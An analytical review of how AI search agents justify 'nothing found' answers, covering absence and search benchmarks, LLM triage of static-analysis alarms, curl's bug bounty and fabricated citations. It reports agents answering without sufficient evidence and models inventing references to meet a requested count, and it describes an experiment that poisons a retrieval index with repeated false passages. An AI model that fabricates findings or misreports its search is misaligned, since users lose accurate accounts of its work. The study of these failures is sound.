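An assistant that is allowed to answer "not here" still has to search well enough to justify that answer. Some researchers think the main problem is that models lack this ability. They say models stop searching too soon, repeat searches that have already failed, and overlook what is missing from the material in front of them. A failed search is weak evidence of absence if the search often misses things that are there, so in their view better scoring, tools and prompts would achieve little until models search better.

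If this view is right, models should make mistakes even when someone asks them directly what is missing and gives them everything they need to find out.

### Naming the lines that someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asks it to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tasks use poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests. The two versions together average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for a modern model.

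The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100. The table shows five of the 14 models. The first two reasoned before answering.

| Model | Average | Pull requests | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
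| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

A model that copied out a whole poem would list every missing line but score only about 18, because nine in ten of the lines it listed would not be missing. Mixtral scored lower than that on poems, although it scored perfectly at finding a sentence that didn't belong in texts of the same length. Without reasoning, Gemini averaged 63.6 and Claude 66.9. Reasoning raised both averages but added about 8,000 tokens per task, more than the texts themselves contained.

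Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism that language models use to draw on earlier text. At each step, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every earlier piece of text, then takes most of its information from the pieces that match best. A deleted line still has keys in the original but none in the copy, so to notice the deletion, the model has to check that nothing in the copy corresponds to that line.

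To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1, as the explanation predicts. But the markers also reveal where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help a human reader too, so the result is weak evidence about attention in particular.

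Fu and colleagues' comparison of deleted and added lines has a similar problem. When they added lines to poems and pull requests instead of deleting them, three models scored at least 86, and close to 100 on poems. But the added lines came from *Harry Potter*, so their subject made them stand out. Lines in the style of the original would have made a fairer comparison.

All 14 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer scores are scarce. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI judges that check medical notes for omissions, still cited the 2025 figures in August 2026. Current models would probably score much higher. Any model that can run code could also compare the two versions with a short program.

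In AbsenceBench, unlike in an ordinary search, the model doesn't know in advance what it is looking for. A developer who asks for the function that ends idle sessions, for example, has already said what to look for. The test is more relevant to whether an agent would notice a gap in its own search, such as a folder it never opened.

### Knowing when a list is complete

An agent that has to find every item of some kind must also decide when there are no more to find. Most tasks in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, require such complete lists. One task is to list every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

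Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent returned exactly the right answer in 66% of the tasks. In another 10% it found everything but added wrong items, in 14% it found only part of the answer, and in 10% it found nothing correct. GPT-5 Pro's results were similar. Missing items and wrong additions were both common, and simply telling a model to search more or less would probably reduce one error and increase the other.

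Some of these errors have causes other than stopping at the wrong time. Gupta and colleagues score only the final list, so an agent that found all the candidates but misapplied a condition also ends up with surplus items. In one case that they call a stopping failure, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but did not filter it as the question required. In another, it found a spreadsheet it could not open and gave up, while the Gemini agent looked elsewhere and got part of the answer.

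The test also can't show whether an agent would correctly report an empty list, because every task has an answer. An agent that claims there is none gets the same mark as one that invents an answer.

### Answering before the evidence suffices

A tester can tell whether agents stop too soon only by looking at what they had found when they answered. Shao, Lin and colleagues built SeekBench for this purpose in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025). After each search, SeekBench rates the evidence as good if it is both clear and sufficient to answer the question. Three experts labelled 190 search records, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493.

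The agents were Qwen2.5-7B, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained to search by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1.

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

All three answered too soon far more often than they held back. The trained agents' answers were right 31.6% of the time when the evidence was good and 8.4% of the time when it was poor. Refining a query or following up on a result improved poor evidence fastest, while repeating a query barely helped.

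The lower figure for the trained agents can be consistent with the finding that this kind of training reduces abstention. An agent that searches better will find good evidence more often, so it has fewer occasions to answer without it, even if it never learns to say "I don't know". Shao and colleagues also removed questions on which an agent got credit for a guess while GPT-4.1-mini gave a good reason for declining. The test therefore provides little evidence of what these agents do when the answer is really missing.

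#### Declining when the search has fallen short

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Demystifying Deep Search*. Their test, WebDetective, has 200 questions that an agent can answer by following a chain of pages in a modified copy of Wikipedia. For example, to find the father of Kane Cornes, an agent can go from Kane's page to his brother's, then to the brother's stepmother's, and then to her husband's. The software hides each name until the agent has visited the page before it. Song and colleagues can therefore tell whether the evidence an agent gathered, together with what the model already knew, was enough to answer the question.

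The test again uses an F1 score, this time to measure how well a model declines to answer when it lacks the evidence. The score falls when the model answers without enough evidence or declines despite having enough.

| Model | Had enough evidence | Answered correctly | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 8.9 |
| o3 | 70.0% | 53.5% | 3.3 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 37.6 |
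| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 28.6 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 13.5% | 54.0 |

GPT-5 lacked the evidence for 42 questions. Its score of 8.9 is what it would get if it declined three questions, two of them correctly. The score for o3, which lacked the evidence for 60 questions, is consistent with correctly declining just one of them.

Song and colleagues describe appropriate refusal as nearly absent, which is true of GPT-5 and o3, but 13 of the 25 models scored above 25. Song and colleagues also suggest that competence and caution may conflict, because no model was strong in both. Grok-4 is some evidence against this, since it answered as many questions correctly as GPT-5 and was much better at declining. All the models are from 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

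Every answer existed, so the right response in these cases was "I did not find it". GPT-5 had enough evidence for 79% of the questions but answered only about half correctly. It often failed to use the evidence it had, and more searching would not fix that.

### Searching to confirm a guess

An agent may run many searches and still explore little if it only checks ideas it already had. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that this is common. Using questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, it traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In every model examined, that information came from the model's own reasoning rather than the search results in more than half of the queries. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

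Failing to confirm five guesses is weak evidence that no answer exists, because the right answer may be one the model never thought of.

The researchers also removed from a fixed collection every document that supported the answer, and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. They compared the results with those of the same models without a search tool. The table shows the share of questions that each model got right in at least one of four attempts.

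| Model | No search tool | Search, with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to fruitless searches that lead agents to abandon answers they already had. The misleading documents make this plausible. But the score counts only correct answers, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. An agent that remembered the answer, found no support for it and said so would also lower the score, although a user who wanted a sourced answer might prefer that.

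People wrote the benchmark's own 335 questions, which were not part of this experiment, using obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without searching. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, DeepSeek v3.2 went from the bottom on BrowseComp to the top on the new questions, while GLM 5.1 fell from first among the open models to the middle. A high score on an older benchmark may therefore reflect a model's memory more than the reliability of its null reports.

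### Repeated false claims that end a search early

An agent can also stop searching early because it has found something that looks like an answer. Yang and colleagues added passages to their Wikipedia index that repeated one false answer in different words, and left the passage with the true answer in place. They then looked at questions the agents had answered correctly before the change.

With one false passage in the index, three versions of Qwen2.5-7B reached the true source in 53 to 72% of runs. With eight, they reached it in 20 to 31%. The false passages took up the top results, and agents stopped searching once they had read one. Search-R1 went from 2.49 searches per question to 1.89. Eight passages that repeated the *true* answer reduced its searches almost as much, to 1.91, so the agent was evidently reacting to the presence of an answer, whether or not it was true.

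Agents that reached the source weighed it fairly well. With eight false passages, they adopted the false answer in 25 to 34% of cases, no more often than with one (27 to 39%). Agents that missed the source adopted it in 70 to 85% of cases with eight false passages. This is good evidence for the view about ability, because repetition misled agents mainly by keeping them from reaching the source. The comparison is imperfect, since agents may have reached the source more often on easier questions. The models are also small.

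Extra searches alone were not enough to prevent false answers. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to keep searching for three turns, it averaged 3.18 searches and still adopted the false answer 55.5% of the time. They then trained agents to search past the repeated claims.

A true answer existed in all these cases, so the errors are not false finds. But an agent that stops at the first passage containing an answer would probably report a false find if no true answer existed.

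### When more searching makes things worse

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against simply telling models to search more. The study tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

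With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their average abstention rate on the unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. The paper's headline figure of 12.8% is a relative drop, measured from a slightly higher average than its results for the individual models give. Much of the fall comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Excluding that model, the average falls by about 2.5 percentage points, and Kimi-K2 did slightly better with search.

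Varying the number of searches o4-mini could make, from 0 to 19, gave a clearer sign of harm. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable questions as the limit rose.

The retrieved passages probably explain this. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort them into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated that the question had none. Six models abstained on unanswerable questions only 16 to 20% of the time when every passage seemed to support an answer, but 89 to 99% of the time when every passage indicated that there was none. Only 13 to 22% of the passages retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer, since people mostly write about what exists. Adding ten artificial passages per question that pointed out the problem raised abstention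 by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked them highly.

Many of these questions need no search. A model can tell from the wording alone that "the capital of Georgia" could refer to a country or a US state. But only a search can answer the developer's question about whether the function exists. The study is therefore better evidence that searching exposes models to misleading material than that models should search less when checking whether something exists.

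### How much an agent should search

The two sets of findings are consistent if each search can turn up either the thing itself or something the model mistakes for it. The formula for belief in absence left out the second possibility. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding the thing if it exists and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance of returning a near match that the model wrongly accepts. If the searches are independent, the two error rates change with the number of searches as follows.

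| Searches | Misses a thing that exists | Reports a find when the thing is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but o4-mini's results follow the same pattern. The first few searches bring most of the benefit, while the risk of a false find keeps growing. Under these assumptions, going from five searches to ten prevents few false nulls and adds many false finds.

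Checking each match more carefully changes this balance. If the model wrongly accepted a near match only 1% of the time, ten searches would produce a false find in about 10% of cases where the item is absent, instead of 40%. A larger search budget can therefore help an agent that checks carefully, but it does little for one that accepts the first plausible passage.

Rewording a failed query is a poor use of a larger search budget. In the developer's case, ten rewordings would be unlikely to find a function that the first query missed, but each could return the database function again.

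## The view that a wrong "nothing found" is the greater danger

An agent that checks each match more strictly makes fewer false finds, but it may also reject things that are there. In some searches that is the worse mistake. A false alarm from a security reviewer wastes a little time, but a flaw the reviewer overlooks stays in the program until somebody else finds it, possibly an attacker. On this view, a system should report uncertain findings too, and developers who train models to withhold them are fixing the less serious of the two errors.

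### When a doubtful find is worth reporting

Let p be the probability that a suspected flaw is real. Reporting it is better than staying silent if

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of checking a false report).

If M is the loss from a miss and C the loss from a check, the condition becomes p > C / (M + C). This is the same rule as for guessing in a test, with C/M in place of the penalty λ. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes. If missing a flaw would waste 20 hours of work, the system should report anything with more than a 1.6% chance of being real. If it would waste only one hour, the threshold is 25%.

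Checks of about that length are normal at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alarms that a static analyser raised about code in Tencent's advertising division. A static analyser is a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Only 105 of the alarms were real bugs. Five employees said in interviews that an alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes to check.

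Checking all 433 alarms at 20 minutes each would take about 144 hours, or 82 minutes per real bug. That time is well spent if a bug in a live system takes a day's work to deal with. Tencent evidently worries more about misses than false alarms, because a second reviewer has to confirm every decision to dismiss an alarm.

The rule assumes that a report leads to a check. If the report is wrong, an agent that edits the code straight away, as many did when given outdated bug reports, makes an unneeded change. A developer who wrongly believes that the database function ends idle sessions also has no reason to check, so the application keeps a security weakness. Reporting a safeguard that does not exist is a false find, but it does the same harm as overlooking a flaw. The case for tolerating false finds therefore applies to reports of problems, not to reports of safeguards.

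### How rarity changes the picture

Suppose 10 of 100 code changes contain a flaw, and a reviewer catches 80% of the flaws but wrongly flags 40% of the clean changes. It flags 8 flawed changes and 36 clean ones, so 8 of its 44 flags are correct. The table shows how the same reviewer would do if flaws were more or less common.

| Changes with a flaw | Reports per 1,000 changes | True reports | Share true | False reports per true one |
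|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 400 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 440 | 80 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 404 | 8 | 2% | 49.5 |

The last column also gives the break-even point. When 1% of changes have a flaw, the reports are worth reading only if missing a flaw is worse than doing about 50 checks.

Many tests use roughly equal numbers of flawed and clean programs, which makes a detector look more precise than it would be in ordinary use. Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested a system in which three copies of one model examine a function from different angles and a smaller model checks their reports. On 132 flawed and 130 clean functions, the system caught every flaw, and 62.9% of its reports were true, so it must have flagged about 60% of the clean functions. At the same rates, about 16% of its reports would be true if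 one function in ten were flawed, and fewer than 2% if one in a hundred were.

The system cost $0.002 per function. Whoever runs such a tool pays almost nothing to produce a report, and someone else may have to spend 20 minutes checking it.

Null reports look better than they are when the thing being looked for is rare. In the example with 100 changes, the reviewer passes 56, of which 54 are clean. Its null reports are therefore right 96% of the time, but 90% of the changes were clean to begin with.

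### Agents that filter false alarms

A second model can check the alarms before a person sees them. This saves time, but every alarm it wrongly dismisses becomes a wrong "nothing found".

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, measured both effects on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which have a planted vulnerability. For 98.3% of the clean programs, at least one of four static analysers raised a false alarm. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, cut that to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of the real vulnerabilities, or 22%. This last rate depended heavily on the type of flaw.

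| Type of vulnerability | Real ones dismissed |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing secure-cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

In the first four rows, the agent can follow untrusted input through the program and see whether it reaches a dangerous place. Judging the other rows depends more on knowing which algorithms and settings are unsafe. The agent sometimes treated those alarms as advice about good practice, or assumed protections that were not there.

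About one in five of the alarms the agent dismissed pointed to a real vulnerability, but half of the benchmark is vulnerable. If only a tenth of the alarms were real, about 3% of the dismissals would be wrong at the same error rates. Xiong and Zhang conclude that such agents should advise reviewers, not suppress alarms on their own.

Results were much better on a newer sample of 50 alarms about C and C++ projects, 28 of them real. The agent dismissed only one real alarm and removed 21 of the 22 false ones. The same model without an agent's tools also dismissed one real alarm but removed only eight false ones. Better investigation can evidently reduce false finds without adding false nulls. The sample was fairly easy, though, because at least 12 of the false alarms claimed that a variable was unused, and the agent could refute those by finding where the variable was used.

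On a third sample, of 50 alarms in real Java projects, setups with GPT-5 removed most of the false alarms but also dismissed about half to two thirds of the real flaws. These rates are rough, because only 19 of the alarms were real and one person labelled most of the sample. All the models date from 2025.

Du and colleagues got more consistent results with Tencent's alarms. Their best method finds the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected bug, then uses a model to check whether those conditions could occur.

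| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% |

Du and colleagues describe this as high recall and prefer the Claude and DeepSeek versions. Whether it is high enough depends on how the harm from a missed bug compares with the time saved. With Claude, the filter would dismiss about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs. At 20 minutes per alarm, that saves 107 hours, or roughly 8 hours for each bug missed. With GPT-4o, it saves about 4.5 hours per missed bug. A company that expects a missed bug to do more harm than those hours are worth should keep checking every alarm by hand.

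They also suggest that the DeepSeek version could replace a round of manual review without making the process less reliable. That seems doubtful because this version loses 14% of the real bugs, and the remaining reviewer may never see the alarms it filters out.

### What happened to the bug bounties

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, have had to handle large numbers of false alarms. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, started its bounty in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

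The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports had once identified real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed a surge in worthless AI-written reports, poorer work by people, and exaggerated findings.

If 5% of reports are real, the cost rule recommends reading them when a miss does more than 19 times the harm of a check. That is very likely true for a program as widely used as curl, and the curl project did keep accepting reports after it stopped rewarding people for sending them. But the rule doesn't account for who bears the burden. A few maintainers did the checking, while the reporters risked almost nothing and might earn a bounty. Each false report also delayed work on the real ones, and this delay grows with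 the length of the queue.

In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the worthless submissions had gone and the confirmed rate was back at 15 to 16%, although nearly every report now involved AI. Ending the payments may have helped. But maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain part of the improvement.

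The volume kept growing, and by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, mostly detailed and credible, according to a passage from Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest. Even true reports can require more work than an overloaded team can do.

The Internet Bug Bounty is a weaker example of harm from false finds. It pools donations to pay for flaws found in open-source software. HackerOne (2026), which runs it, paused new submissions on 27 March. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, cites the pause as a sign that false reports are overwhelming maintainers. But HackerOne said it paused submissions because AI-assisted research now finds flaws faster than open-source projects can fix them. The programme also paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed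 and published, so it was not paying for false ones. Node.js then paused its own bounty, which the Internet Bug Bounty had funded (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

More recent reports raise the question of what counts as false. In November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and found one completely wrong. The fix proposed for that one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. So 11% of the reports identified a real vulnerability, but 91% identified something worth fixing. The team had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Even so, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

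### A flaw that reviewers confirmed and a test refuted

Asking more models to check a report is easier than asking a maintainer, but their agreement can be weak evidence that the report is correct. Agarwal spent 31 days using AI agents to look for defects in security libraries and other software. In the first search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the agents reported a flaw that would have let an outsider learn about encrypted data from how the library responds to altered messages.

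No such flaw existed. Agarwal writes in some places that more than 80 agents endorsed the claim, and in others that ten dedicated reviewers did. The search used more than 80 agents, so the ten were probably the ones that examined this claim closely. Either way, the endorsement was unanimous. Then another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. If the flaw had been real, the library would have responded differently to two kinds of wrong key, but its responses were identical.

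All the reviewers had made the same false assumption about what a correctly formatted message implies. Agarwal cites research in which, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Ten reviewers built on similar models therefore provide far fewer than ten independent checks.

In later searches, Agarwal told some agents to disprove each suspected flaw, brought in a model from a different company and required a test wherever one was possible. This process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Four findings from the project received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

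One of those four was nearly a false null. Agents had unanimously rejected a suspected flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for ways the flaw could matter, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough. The process is good evidence that tests can remove false finds, but Agarwal did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many of the other rejected candidates were real flaws.

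### Why a demonstration can confirm a flaw but not its absence

One example is enough to prove that a program has a flaw. If someone supplies an input that makes the program misbehave, anyone can run the program on that input and confirm the flaw, no matter how unsure the model was beforehand or how many reviewers disagreed.

A claim that a program has no flaws covers every possible input and every kind of misbehaviour. Even a function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing a billion of them per second would take almost 600 years, and most programs accept far more varied input. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once, but only for the properties that someone has written down, and it relies on assumptions about the rest of the system.

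A narrower null report is easier to support. The OpenSSL tests worked because the supposed flaw implied a specific prediction, which was false. They did not rule out other flaws, and Agarwal's second search of OpenSSL found a real one.

This difference suggests a way to keep most of the benefit of reporting doubtful finds. The agent can investigate anything above a very low threshold, try to demonstrate it, and send people only what it could demonstrate, with the remaining suspicions listed separately. The agent then does most of the checking. Bounty programmes are moving in this direction. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* calls for clear steps to reproduce a flaw and evidence of its impact, whether a person or a tool drafted the report. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in submissions that lack such evidence.

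Demonstrations can still mislead. One of Agarwal's appeared to detect secret information leaking from the encryption library wolfSSL, but it had detected a value that it had computed itself. Even a sound demonstration may not prove that a flaw matters for security. OSS Scanner's findings came with code to reproduce them, yet most were ordinary bugs.

Some flaws also produce no visible misbehaviour. A program that uses a weak hashing method runs normally, and a practical attack on it may be hard to build. An agent that reports only the flaws it can demonstrate will tend to miss the kinds that Xiong and Zhang's agent already dismissed most often.

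How much a clean report tells you depends on the type of flaw. Suppose an alarm has a 50% chance of being real and the agent dismisses it. Using Xiong and Zhang's miss rates in the earlier formula for belief in absence, that chance falls to about 1% if the alarm concerned SQL injection, but only to about 46% if it concerned weak hashing. The second dismissal adds almost no information, although the agent might word both the same way.

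curl's experience shows how little a nearly clean scan can settle. In May 2026, Mythos, an Anthropic model, reported five vulnerabilities in its code. According to ThreatCluster's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the maintainers found that one was real and of low severity, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. By early October, as Stenberg announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), 22 more vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, including curl's first of high severity since 2023. Some of them may have entered the code after May. But anyone who had read the May result as proof that curl was almost free of flaws would probably have been wrong.

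A useful clean report would therefore state which files the agent examined, which kinds of flaw it looked for, what it ran, and how often it catches each kind in tests. Others can evaluate and build on a claim like "I found no SQL injection in these 40 files", but no search of this kind can provide the evidence needed to claim "The code is secure".

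## What invented citations and software packages show about the cause

Databases list most published papers, and registries list the software packages that programmers can install, so checking that a paper or package does not exist is much easier than checking that a program has no flaws. Invented citations and packages are therefore good evidence about what causes false finds. The model may be filling gaps in its memory, the request may be pushing it to produce something, or it may have had no good way to look the thing up.

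### Asking models to cite, and telling them not to

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models without search tools on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software looked up the 69,557 citations the models produced in three scholarly databases. The share without a good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

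In another 3,030 responses, the models explained the same topics without being asked for papers, and none contained a formal citation. The models therefore fabricated citations only when asked to cite, and Naser concludes that the fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic".

The prompts in the appendix undercut this conclusion. The control prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", while the main prompt included "List at least 8 papers". The result shows that models obey an instruction not to cite, which also prevents them from citing anything false. A better control would have been a prompt about the topic that didn't mention citations.

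The request may also have more effect on what a model invents than on whether it invents something. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) found that models gave more invalid references under stricter citation requirements. Without such requirements, the models more often made unsupported claims instead.

Naser's other results suggest that the model and the topic matter too. The models' rates differed fivefold on the same prompts. The rate was 26.6% for AI papers and 50.1% for structural engineering. It was also higher when the prompt asked for recent papers (74.1%) than for foundational ones (55.0%). Both figures are above the overall rate of 42%, so the rate was presumably much lower in a third condition, in which models chose five papers from a list they were given.

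Many of the "hallucinated" citations were probably real papers with some details wrong. Naser's software scored each citation from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and labeled anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of the citations labeled hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. When GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 citations in that range, it classified 71 as real. Treating the whole range as real cuts the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%, and Haiku 4.5's from 56.8% to 22.8%.

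Agreement between models was a useful sign that a paper existed. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model cited matched a database record, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models cited. Models probably remember the same famous papers but make different mistakes. The 95.6% may be too high, because models that chose from the same list would also agree, and Naser doesn't say whether the count excludes those citations. Requiring agreement would also discard real but obscure papers, which researchers may need the most help finding.

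### What models remember about papers

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) provides more direct evidence about memory. GPT-4.1, without a search tool, suggested five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Niimi checked all 100 citations by hand and found that 15 were completely correct, 68 referred to real papers but got details wrong, and 17 referred to papers that did not exist.

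Among the real papers, the details were more accurate for those cited more often, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. For papers with more than about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word. The requests differed only in topic, so their wording can't explain this pattern. A likely explanation is that widely cited papers appear more often in the training text.

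Niimi found that one invented marketing reference combined some authors, part of a title and a journal from different real publications. This resembles the invented birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory.

### Whether a search tool helps

If a missing lookup were the only cause of invented references, giving models a search tool should nearly eliminate them. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, with and without online search. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% across models, and search had no consistent effect. But the researchers turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A model with a search tool also may not look up each paper before citing it.

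Models with search tools also cite web pages that may never have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten such models and agents. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, though some of those pages may have existed without being archived.

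Agents that search in many steps had both the highest rate and one of the lowest. Gemini's deep research agent invented 13.3% of its links, and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect how it works.

Memory still seems to matter when models can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the publication details of 931 real papers. All three had to use search, but only 50.9% of their entries were completely correct. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones.

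Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this gap to heavy reliance on memory, but search engines also take time to index new papers. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. All of these papers appeared after its training cutoff in October 2024, so memory can't explain the drop, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to indexing.

#### A better place to look

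The quality of the search tool can make a large difference. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague descriptions of 104 real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model used either web search or DBLP, a database of computer science publications. With DBLP, it either wrote the reference itself or had software copy the record.

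| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, false details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The database eliminated false details and nearly all false nulls. It hardly reduced the number of wrong papers, because several real papers can fit a vague description. The comparison favours DBLP, since Szeider took all 104 papers from it. A researcher looking for a paper that DBLP doesn't cover would get worse results.

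Checking a reference after the model has written it also helps. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and reports whether a dead one was ever archived in the Wayback Machine. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. A working link may also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

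A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, had the same tool, but 7.5% of its links were still dead at the end. It kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Like Search-R1 after its failed searches, it gave an answer despite feedback that it had found nothing.

### Asking for more papers than the model can find

The most direct test of a false find would be to ask for papers on a topic that has none, but no experiment described here does this. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested ChatGPT-5 with web search on four questions about a treatment for heart failure.

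When asked for ten references at a time, ChatGPT-5 invented none. Di Febo and colleagues then asked it for as many clinical studies on each topic as a published review had included, which was between 11 and 22. This time it invented 10 of the references (17%). Nine were on the same emerging topic, and all ten came after the eleventh item in a list.

ChatGPT-5 seems to have run out of studies it could find and invented more to reach the number requested. The reviews had found enough real studies, so an honest answer would have been a shorter list with a note that there might be more. The longer request also excluded reviews and set a cutoff date, so the number of studies requested may not have been the only cause.

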